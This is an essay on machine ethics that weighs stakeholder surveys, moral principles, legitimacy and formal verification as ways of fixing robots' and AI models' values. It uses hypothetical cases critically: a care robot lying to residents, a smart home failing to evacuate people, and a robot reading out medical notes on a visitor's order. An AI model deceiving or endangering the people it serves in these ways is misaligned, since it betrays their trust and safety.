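The argument moves from a premise about what people think to a conclusion about what is permissible. Kim and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the rule against such arguments, which is that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. A normative statement is about what is right, wrong, good or bad. "Many people find deception to be unethical" mentions ethics but isn't normative, because someone who sees nothing wrong with deception can accept it.

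Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what" makes the argument valid, but then the builder has to justify the premise. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) reject such a premise in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the work, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people instead. Designers can keep a machine away from bad examples, but then they are relying on their own principles to decide what good behaviour is.

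A defender of stakeholder sign-off could use a better premise: a machine may do whatever everyone it affects would accept after full reflection. This would rule out slavery, provided the enslaved people are among those who must agree. But the premise is still a moral principle, and a survey showing that people agree about the robot is not evidence for it. A survey asking whether they accept the principle would also show only what they accept.

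Agreement, however, can change how people may treat one another. In 1964 the philosopher John Searle argued that one can derive that Jones ought to pay five dollars from the fact that he promised to. Critics replied that the argument relies on an unstated premise that people ought to keep their promises. Whoever is right, Mr Smith's answer both expresses an opinion about lying and gives the robot permission to lie to him, as a patient gives a surgeon permission to operate. His daughter's answer gives no such permission, but a builder who simply counts survey responses treats the two answers alike.

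### Testing a plan against principles

Kim and colleagues propose taking principles from moral philosophy and using surveys only to supply facts. They begin with an action plan, which states an agent's reasons and what the agent will do when those reasons apply. A moral principle then implies a test proposition, which must be true if the plan is ethical. Evidence about people's behaviour, beliefs and values helps establish whether the proposition is true.

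One of their three principles, generalisation, comes from Kant. It requires an agent to be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security and the thief could no longer expect to get away with it.

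Kim and colleagues apply the same principle to an ambulance:

1. *State the plan.* If using the siren and lights will get the ambulance to its destination sooner, the driver (or the software's designer) will use them. Call the reason C and the action A.
2. *Derive the test proposition.* The agent, a, must be able to believe rationally that every ambulance could follow this plan while the siren and lights still saved time. In symbols, ◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)). Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe", P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒ₓ means that x treats the reason as justifying the action.
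3. *Check the facts.* Find out what other drivers would do if ambulances used their sirens on every trip, including routine ones. If most drivers would ignore the sirens, the sirens would no longer save time. The test proposition is then false and the plan is unethical.

The survey in the third step covers what drivers would do, not whether they think the plan is right. A builder could respond by limiting the siren to emergencies. Drivers would then have a reason to keep making way, so the narrower plan could pass.

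Moral opinions can also matter as facts about how people will behave. In some places, drivers think it is wrong to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic, while in others they expect it and make allowances. The principle of doing the most good applies in both places, but pulling out is more likely to cause a crash where other drivers don't expect it. A car's designer therefore needs to know the local view, even though that view doesn't determine what is right.

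The care home's rule may fail the generalisation test. Suppose every care robot lied whenever a lie would get someone to exercise, and residents knew this. The builder could ask them whether they would still believe a robot that said it was going to the junkyard. If most said no, the lies would stop working and the plan would be unethical, even though the same residents had unanimously approved it.

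Passing the tests doesn't guarantee right behaviour either. Kim and colleagues present their principles (generalisation, maximising utility and respecting autonomy) as necessary conditions, say there may be others, and don't try to defend the ones they chose. Some of their verdicts are also doubtful. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans. They count braking as compatible with the other driver's plans because it might not cause a collision, "even if this is improbable".

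Now suppose braking has a 99 per cent chance of killing four people in the car behind. The test still requires the driver to brake, and the utility principle can't change this because it only compares plans that respect autonomy. Many people would reject this verdict and revise the principle, as reflective equilibrium allows. Their moral judgements would then shape the principle as well as supply facts, which makes it hard to keep principles and opinions as separate as the method requires.

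### What agreement guarantees depends on what morality is

Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2025), argue that researchers who score machines on ethics usually assume one answer, moral realism, without defending it. Whether stakeholders' sign-off can guarantee correct behaviour also depends on which answer is right.

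| View | What makes an act right | What unanimous, reflective agreement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion | Nothing, though it may be evidence |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular society or group | Rightness by that group's standards |
| Idealised responses | What people would approve of in ideal conditions | Rightness, if the conditions were ideal |
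| Contractualism | Principles that nobody could reasonably reject | Nothing, though it may be evidence |

Under realism, everyone in the care home could be mistaken about lying, just as everyone in a village could be mistaken about the distance to the moon. Survey data would then be only a proxy for the moral facts, and nobody has shown how accurate a proxy it is.

Relativism is the view most favourable to stakeholder sign-off. If an act is right whenever it fits a group's standards, and the encoding states those standards accurately, a robot that follows the encoding behaves rightly by those standards. But the home may be in a town where most people think lying to the elderly is disgraceful, and relativism does not determine whether the robot should follow the home's standards or the town's. It also implies that an abolitionist in a society that fully accepts slavery is wrong by that society's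 standards. By the same reasoning, a car that sacrifices members of a despised minority could be behaving rightly. Many philosophers reject relativism because of such consequences.

Other philosophers define rightness by the reactions of idealised people. Roderick Firth's 1952 version used an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial. If the care home's stakeholders had met conditions like these, the behaviour they agreed on would be right by definition. No actual group meets them, and a builder can't measure how far a group falls short, so this guarantee has little practical use.

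The best-known version of contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is about principles that people could not reasonably reject, so stakeholders' actual agreement does not show that a principle passes the test. A generous resident might accept being deceived although she could reasonably refuse, and a manager might unreasonably reject a rule that robots must knock because it wastes a few seconds. Asking people is still valuable on this view, because a builder is unlikely to think of every burden a rule imposes. But someone then has to judge how serious each objection is, which can't be done by counting the people who raise it.

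Some philosophers deny that there are moral truths. Emotivists think that moral claims express feelings, and error theorists think that they are all false. On either view, a survey can measure people's attitudes but not moral facts, because there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that AI researchers should talk about values instead of ethics, because this forces them to say whose values they mean. That would make many claims more honest, but it would also replace "this robot behaves correctly" with the much weaker claim that "this robot does what these people value".

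### Can a large crowd be trusted to find the answer?

Even if agreement doesn't make an act right, a large crowd might be very good at finding out what is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, supplied the mathematics for this defence in the same work of 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each of n voters has the same probability p of choosing it, that they vote independently, and that n is odd. The probability that the majority is correct is

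P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, and it makes a crowd of mediocre judges look almost infallible.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 2 per cent of the time. Consulting more people then makes the wrong answer more likely. Voters could easily be wrong more often than right on moral questions, because a whole society can share a prejudice.

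Voters who are right more often than not can still produce an unreliable majority if they aren't independent. For example, a survey company might choose one of two wordings at random and give it to all 101 respondents. Each respondent is right 80 per cent of the time with the clear wording and 40 per cent with the misleading one, for an average of 60 per cent. But the majority is almost always right with the clear wording and almost always wrong with the misleading one, so it is right only about 51 per cent of the time overall. The dispute over "equal treatment" and "indiscriminate killing" suggests that wording can affect a whole sample in this way.

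Complete agreement is also hard to interpret. If 101 independent voters were each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them would agree is less than one in a billion billion. So when real people all agree, either the answer is clear to nearly everyone or something else, such as a shared upbringing, has led them all to it. The first explanation is more plausible in the case of the fire at night, and the second is more plausible in a society that accepts slavery.

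To know whether voters are right 60 or 40 per cent of the time, someone must compare their answers with the correct ones. Baum makes this point about the claim that crowds produce "better results". If the crowd's own views were the standard, the claim would mean only that the crowd does well by its own views. The standard has to come from a moral view that someone holds before consulting anyone. Kim and colleagues (2019) raise the same problem for Anderson and Anderson's use of ethicists. Nobody can show that ethicists tend to judge correctly without another way to identify correct judgements.

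A defender could test the crowd on clear cases, such as whether to evacuate a burning house. This is better than not testing it, but good results would not guarantee that the crowd can be trusted on harder cases. The tester knows the answers to the clear cases mostly because nobody disputes them, and people who find those cases easy may do no better than chance on the kidney dilemmas.

In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the resulting model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a comparison model and did equally well on standard tests. This seems to be evidence of a wise crowd, but that judgement assumes that less bias is better, a standard set by the researchers who chose the bias test rather than by the participants.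 The researchers would presumably have been unhappy if the public's principles had made the model more prejudiced.

### Legitimacy is a different guarantee

People can have good reasons to accept a decision they think is wrong. Someone who votes for the losing side in a fair election usually accepts that the winners may govern, without concluding that their policies are right. The winners' authority comes from the procedure, and philosophers call this kind of authority legitimacy. Many people who want the public to have a say in AI care mainly about legitimacy.

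A policy can have either legitimacy or rightness without the other. If an engineer secretly programs the care robot never to lie, the policy may be right, but nobody has authorised the engineer to impose it. If the home debates the matter openly and votes for lying, the policy has some authority even if it is wrong. A vote can also confer legitimacy when people disagree, but under realism it cannot make a wrong answer right. Legitimacy can also lapse as residents change. Someone who moves in a year later has had no say, although the lies are just as right or wrong as before.

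A survey doesn't automatically provide legitimacy either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the principles most participants in Collective Constitutional AI chose would govern the model in every case, even when its user disagreed with them. The losers of an election have reason to accept the result partly because every citizen has the right to vote. A user whom the researchers never invited has much less reason to accept the results of a survey of 1,000 strangers.

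Baum observes that giving people a say conflicts with relying on the wisdom of crowds, which requires choosing a moral view in advance. A builder can have both reasons for consulting people but should know which one a particular survey serves. The people surveyed must have some power over the result if the survey is meant to secure legitimacy, but the builder can overrule them if it is meant only to collect evidence.

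### Germany's rule for driverless cars

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical rules for driverless cars. The transport ministry, BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). *Drucksache 18/13500*, a paper from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), summarises the rule for unavoidable accidents. Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex, or weigh victims against one another. People who help to create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

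The German commission reported more than a year before Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine's results, so it did not knowingly overrule them. But it prohibited several of the distinctions that visitors to the site favoured, including age, where they strongly preferred to save the young. If public preferences made behaviour right, either the commission's rule or the survey would have to be mistaken.

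The commission's rule resembles a 2006 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because doing so would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. A principle like this is meant to hold even when most people would prefer to break it, so a poll showing that preference is a weak objection.

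A rule that favours the young is less obviously unfair than one that favours women, because anyone who grows old has also been young, so the rule could protect everyone equally over a whole lifetime. A better objection is that someone who is already 80 when driverless cars arrive would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit. This is an argument about fairness, and its strength doesn't depend on how people responded to the Moral Machine.

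The commission's principles also leave important cases unresolved. The parliamentary paper adds that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries might be defensible within these limits, and that the commission wanted more research and discussion. Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* reports that the commission thought nobody could program a clear solution to such dilemmas. A manufacturer that follows the rule still has to decide whether its car should swerve to hit one person instead of five.

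The case doesn't prove that the commission was right. Bigman and Gray's participants mostly agreed with it when they could choose a car that ignored personal features, so it isn't clear that the public disagrees with the commission. The commission's members were appointed, not elected. They may have had better arguments than the Moral Machine's visitors, but their authority to bind German drivers depends on what ministers and parliament do with the rules.

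### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes what the company did when public opinion differed from its own rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

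The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec.

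Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Two summaries of the report, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same main examples.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's grounds |
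|---|---|---|
| State that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fitted OpenAI's stated intentions, but needed more research and product work |

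The two proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt both had considerable support, but the company held back for different reasons. It agreed with participants about erotica in principle but thought it wasn't yet ready to offer it safely. A few weeks later, it announced that it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). On tailored political content, OpenAI put its own judgement of the risks above the participants' preferences. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* still prohibits using its products for scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

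OpenAI had a good reason to overrule the participants on political targeting. The participants judged one reply at a time, and a persuasive message to one voter looks harmless. They were not shown that sending a different message to each of ten million voters could manipulate an election. OpenAI therefore treated the survey as evidence that other evidence could outweigh. This is sensible, and it is incompatible with the view that public approval makes a model's behaviour correct.

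The survey did less for legitimacy, which OpenAI calls a key goal of the work. The company chose the requests, decided which proposals to accept, and didn't show participants the final proposals for approval. It also said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI admits that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad group of its staff approves the final version, while outsiders can comment but have no vote.

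In a follow-up called *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' views into criteria for scoring a model's replies. They warn that a higher score "is not always better", because the criteria reflect the crowd's biases and may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. They recommend using the score to measure how closely a model matches these people's preferences, a use that the data can support.

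### Giving principles and opinion different jobs

Builders can combine principles with public opinion. *An Approach for Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion to Guide Public Policy* (2020) proposes a procedure for policies that involve conflicting values. Edmond Awad of the Moral Machine wrote it with Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built GenEth, and Beishui Liao, who helped design the Jiminy systems. In the procedure, researchers write short scenarios that each present a choice between values, and members of the public say what they would choose. Machine learning then extracts principles that compactly state the policy those choices imply. An autonomous system can follow the principles, and legislators can read and debate them.

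This is a clear improvement on averaging millions of clicks into a list of weights. But the resulting principles are summaries of public opinion, so Kim and colleagues' objection still applies. Any principles independent of public opinion have to enter earlier, when someone decides which values the scenarios should contain. For example, a researcher who accepts the German commission's rule would leave out the victims' age and sex, so the public could not take them into account.

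The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, worked in the opposite order. *Apertus* (2025) describes how they wrote a charter of 11 principles for controversial topics, drawing on Swiss traditions such as direct democracy and privacy, and then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed. A survey at this stage can expose a principle that seems alien to the people who will live with it, but it is less likely to expose a mistake that the drafters share with the public. In 1959, about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected votes for women in national elections. A charter written that year could have left women out and still passed a survey of the electorate.

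Relying on people's opinions is most justified for questions that have no right answer apart from what people want. The care home can ask residents what time they would like to exercise and how often the robot should remind them. Whether the robot may lie to them is a question for moral argument, in which their objections are evidence. If that argument shows that the robot may lie only to people who have agreed to it, the home will have to ask each resident for permission, and the other residents can't outvote someone who refuses.

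## What testing and formal proof add

Suppose the care home decides that its robot may lie only to residents who have agreed to be lied to. The staff still need to know whether the robot's program follows this rule, and whether the rule leads to the behaviour they expect. Dennis and Fisher describe a check for each. An implementation check establishes that the program follows its ethical theory, which often means it always chooses the least bad option according to that theory. A scenario check establishes that the machine takes the expected action in a specified situation or class of situations. The smart home that would not evacuate people could have passed an implementation check, because it was following double effect, but it failed in the scenario of a fire at night.

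### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used these laws as an ethical code for testing. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge the laws' obvious shortcomings, but the strict order of the laws makes them convenient for testing a program that ranks options.

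The robot shares a space with a person and several objects, some of them dangerous. If the person seems to be heading towards danger, a planner identifies points where the robot could intercept the person. A simulator predicts the outcome of going to each point, and a program called the governor uses the three laws to compare these options.

To verify the governor, the researchers separated it from the rest of the robot and used a model checker to test it on every possible set of comparisons between two or three tasks. Comparing two tasks under one law has three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. With two tasks and three laws, there are three comparisons, which give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, so there are nine comparisons and 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations.

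Dennis, in *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, a talk at the FEAR workshop on ethical robots in November 2025, gives the property that the team proved for the third law:

□((B current_plan(task 1) ∧ P(task 2 ≺_rd task 1)) → (P(task 1 ≺_ro task 2) ∨ P(task 1 ≺_hd task 2)))

Here □ means "always", B marks what the governor believes, and P marks what it receives from its surroundings. The symbol ≺ means "is better than", judged by danger to the robot (rd), the robot's orders (ro) or danger to the human (hd). So if the robot picks task 1 when task 2 would be safer for itself, task 1 must be better at obeying orders or protecting the human. As Dennis and Fisher summarise, the robot breaks the third law only if every alternative breaks the first or second.

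This formula alone would still allow a bad choice. Suppose task 1 follows an order more closely, but task 2 is safer for both the robot and the person. A robot that picks task 1 satisfies the formula even though it puts the order above the person's safety. To rule this out, the team would also need to prove that the robot never picks a task when another would keep the person safer. Dennis and Fisher mention the third law only as an example, so they may have checked this too. But somebody has to think of each property before a model checker can prove it.

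A robot that never picked a task would also satisfy the formula, so the team proved that the governor eventually selects one. The smart home, which did nothing in the fire, would have failed a check like this.

Dennis adds that the proofs hold only if the comparisons are transitive. Suppose task 1 is safer for the person than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. Whichever task the robot picks, another is safer, as in the care home's voting cycle. Bremner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. That is a safe assumption about distances, but a robot that compared tasks by majority vote could not rely on it.

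The proof also takes the simulator's predictions as given. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will turn left, the governor may choose correctly among the wrong options. Dennis describes a proof for a similar robot that states such an assumption. It shows that if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes to be in danger, the person will not fall into a hole. The researchers also calculated the probability of a fall, which is useful when the assumption may not hold.

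Dennis and Fisher did not check Asimov's laws against stakeholders' values, and the laws probably wouldn't match a care home's values. The second law could make a robot read out a resident's medical notes because a visitor told it to, and the proof that the robot follows the laws would still be valid.

### An aircraft that has to land

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses an uncrewed aircraft for a scenario check. In Dennis and Fisher's account of the work, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and has up to four places to land. Its four principles, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property.

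| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The model checker tried all 16 combinations of available sites, including having nowhere to land. The researchers checked that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available, and made similar checks for the other sites. The ranking doesn't determine whether to prefer the road or the power lines, because both put only property at risk.

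The landing scenario can reveal a mistake that an implementation check would miss. Dennis and Fisher write the ranking with property first and people last, using > to mean "less bad to violate". A developer who misread the symbol might enter the ranking backwards. The aircraft would still pass an implementation check, because it would always choose the best plan according to the reversed ranking. But it would fail the scenario by choosing the field with people in it over the empty road.

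Other mistakes would go undetected. The four sites put only people or property at risk, so the aircraft's choices depend only on which of these ranks higher. Four principles have 24 possible strict orders, and people rank above property in 12 of them. All 12 would pass, including one in which the aircraft ranks above human life.

Another of the team's scenarios, which Dennis describes, could catch that error. The aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and damage itself and perhaps hit people, or continue and perhaps hit a crewed aircraft. It turns left. If hitting a crewed aircraft counts as harming people, an aircraft that gave priority to its own safety would continue instead.

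Three scenarios would be enough to confirm the whole ranking: one with a choice between people and animals, one between animals and the aircraft, and one between the aircraft and property. But to use the second scenario, the builders would have to know whether the aircraft should crash to avoid hitting a sheep.

### Where the expected answers come from

In the landing scenario, the researchers themselves decided what the aircraft should do. Few people would object to landing in an empty field, but people might disagree about the sheep. If the builders ask stakeholders, the answers will depend on how they word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the replies. These problems are milder in uncontroversial cases, where participants in the kidney studies hardly ever changed their answers. Scenario checks are therefore most reliable when builders already have little doubt about what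 is right.

Some builders use experts instead. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and Anderson favour. A machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's. The ethicist's answers become the standard, and a machine can match them for bad reasons.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that testing machines on moral dilemmas is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no agreed answer to score a machine against. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out why people judge similar cases differently. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to examine the ethics of abortion. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people, even though this would kill one other person, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Comparing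 such cases can help explain people's intuitions, but it doesn't show which actions are correct.

LaCroix sometimes says that dilemmas have no right answers, which is a stronger claim than the objection requires. He accepts that builders could use dilemmas for validation if they had established which moral theory was correct, but they haven't. Dilemmas can still help check an implementation, since a program meant to follow utilitarianism should divert the trolley whether or not utilitarianism is true.

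LaCroix also criticises the aircraft researchers for trying to find the "least unethical" choice, because this assumes they already know what makes one choice less unethical than another. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the aircraft follows its ranking, but it does count against using that proof to call the aircraft ethical.

Many useful tests don't involve dilemmas. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, argues that the field has concentrated too much on hard cases and neglected basic moral competence. Potential users of a household robot want to know whether it will interrupt its work to stop a child falling down the stairs. Potential users of a medical system want to know whether it will put patients ahead of its designers' deals with drug companies. Builders can test for both behaviors without settling any philosophical dispute.

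For harder cases, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan suggest that a test allow a range of acceptable outcomes. When a resident misses a painkiller, a test could accept logging the lapse or reminding her again, but reject physically restraining her. The resident, her daughter and the nurse could all agree on this test despite their different preferences. The test would detect a dangerous robot, but it wouldn't determine whether the robot should tell the daughter.

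### Properties that need no agreed verdict

Builders can sometimes find a fault in how a machine decides without knowing what it should have decided. Szabo and Modgil's hospital robot went to one room although both its ethical theories gave the other a higher score. A check for unanimity would have exposed the fault. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* proposes several properties for assessing ethical reasoners, including some from social choice theory.

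Dennis's talk lists another such property, resistance to fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define fanaticism as what happens when theories with very little support dominate a decision. In their example, a firefighting robot has time for only one of two rooms. The right room is burning and contains a collapsed person. The left room is behind a closed door, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its four listed residents are at home.

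The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. Its version of deontology, a theory based on duties, favours the person in immediate danger. Utilitarianism has 99 per cent of the weight because nearly all the robot's stakeholders support it. The robot multiplies each theory's score by its weight and adds the results, a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness.

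| | Weight | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted total | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right-hand room, which is the better choice under deontology, although deontology has only 1 per cent of the weight. The left-hand room scores 1 point higher under utilitarianism and the right-hand room scores 9,000 points higher under deontology, so deontology would determine the choice at any weight above 1/9,001, or about 0.011 per cent.

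Szabo and colleagues turn this into a property that they can prove or disprove. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions it starts with, someone could add theories with a combined weight of at most k that would dictate the result. The added theories dictate the result if the method ranks the actions as it would if only those theories counted, and differently from how it would rank them using only the others. The researchers proved the following results for k between 0 and 0.5:

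- *Expected choiceworthiness* is k-fanatical for every k, however small.
- *Maximin*, which picks the action whose lowest score is highest, is also k-fanatical for every k.
- *The trimmed mean* discards the most extreme scores at each end, up to a chosen share of the weight. It resists theories with a combined weight up to that share, but not above it.
- *The weighted median* is not k-fanatical for any k.

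Trimming up to 10 per cent at each end, or using the median, would remove deontology from the decision and send the robot to the left room. But the median always follows a theory with 51 per cent of the weight, even if that theory only slightly prefers an action that a theory with the other 49 per cent considers monstrous. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be a serious drawback and favour a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

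None of these proofs depends on which room is the correct choice. Many firefighters might choose the right-hand room, because someone is certainly inside. The objection is that a theory with almost no support determined the choice. But whether that is a fault is a moral question. Someone who thinks that even a small chance of doing something terrible should count heavily may prefer expected choiceworthiness, so stakeholders could disagree about the property as well as about which room to choose.

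### Whether shared benchmarks exist

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a way of scoring the results. Dennis said in the 2025 talk that machine ethics had no widely expected benchmarks and no standard properties that every system should have. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan describe several attempts, including a small set of crowd-sourced dilemmas, a set of eldercare cases, and 15 text-based adventure games with notes on the morality of players' actions. They know of none used outside the team that made it.

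Researchers have produced many more tests for language models, but most measure agreement with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 75 per cent compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer from the public, experts or another source, and only 15 per cent assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. *Beyond Verdicts* recommends assessing reasonableness and consistency instead of looking for one true answer.

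Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two abilities that such tests often confuse: predicting how a population will judge a question, and deriving a judgement correctly from a moral theory and the relevant facts. A model can predict that most people would save five lives over one while giving a reason that doesn't support that choice. It can also apply Kant's theory correctly and reach a conclusion that most people reject. Kierans and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for testing moral reasoning. They add that each team writes its own list of principles, so nobody can properly compare the scores.

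A machine may also judge correctly but act badly. In an example from Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, a chatbot can recognise that making pornographic images of someone's former partner is wrong, but it makes the right moral choice only if it refuses. *EEFA* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It proposes a way to evaluate their behaviour but has no experimental results yet.

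Most tests also give the model the morally relevant details. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which the model had to pick out those details from a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether a model requests more information when it needs it. A care robot has to detect the pill on the floor before it can decide whom to tell, and a model that scores well on written descriptions of missed doses might never detect a real one.

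### When the rules come from data

The Asimov and aircraft proofs work because the rules are explicit. According to Dennis and Fisher, the same techniques apply to a system that learns its rules, provided it stores them in a readable form. A model checker could prove that a medication robot follows a principle it learned from ethicists' verdicts. The proof would not show that the verdicts were right or that the robot drew the right principle from them.

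A neural network trained directly on verdicts has no separate list of rules for an engineer to check. Proofs about such systems usually give probabilities that depend on strong assumptions, and Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that formally verifying the ethics of these systems might be beyond current methods. Builders can still test them. If a robot behaves acceptably in all 3,000 of a set of randomly chosen situations, its builder can be 95 per cent confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations.

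This calculation assumes that the test situations are typical of those the robot will meet, but a typical sample can leave out the most important situations. If one night in 10,000 brings a fire, a random sample of 3,000 nights has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that rare, high-risk cases would make it impossible to benchmark ethics even if everyone agreed on the moral facts. They are right that no finite set of cases can certify a machine, but builders can deliberately include a fire in the tests, and a machine that fails that test certainly needs repair.

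Test results can also become outdated. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan point out that companies keep changing their chatbots' training, safety rules and hidden instructions, sometimes without changing the product's name. They recommend recording the exact version and settings, and repeating the tests over time. Snoswell and colleagues add that newer models' training data may include published test cases, so a good score could partly reflect memorization.

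*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a way to make learned behaviour easier to correct. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying to earn a numerical reward. The reward is a misleading measure of ethics because using it means assuming that the right action is whichever one earns the most. The proposed agent acts on moral reasons, and a human judge can correct a reason that leads to a bad choice. If the agent's behaviour keeps leading to bad results, the judge may need to reconsider their own reasoning. An evaluator can therefore look for the source of a mistake, but the agent still depends on the judge's views.

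### Rechecking a machine after it has learned

Dennis and Fisher suggest that a learning machine should recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag conflicts. This would work best if the machine did it before each change took effect, since a house checked only once a month could run for weeks on a dangerous rule.

A flag shows that the machine's new rule conflicts with the standard, but either could be wrong. Suppose a standard scenario requires a care robot to report every missed dose, and the robot learns that a lucid resident wants nobody told when she skips her painkillers. The robot raises a flag, although the resident arguably has the better case. If it had learned the same rule about insulin from a confused resident, the flag could save her life. Someone has to review each conflict, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

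Somebody also has to write the standard. A manufacturer could write it, but its judgement would then override that of the people who live with the machine. Having stakeholders write it would bring back the problems of asking them. For some scenarios, builders can rely on the law, and Dennis's list of basic "sanity checks" includes legal constraints as well as overriding safety concerns. Laws have public authority that a manufacturer lacks, but they leave many of a care home's choices open, and some laws are unjust.

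*Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues) reports that a panel at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026 discussed letting users specify their agents' values themselves. A standard limited to emergencies and legal duties would leave users the most freedom to do this, but it would miss many harmful preferences. A broader standard would catch more of them but would overrule residents more often about how they want to live.
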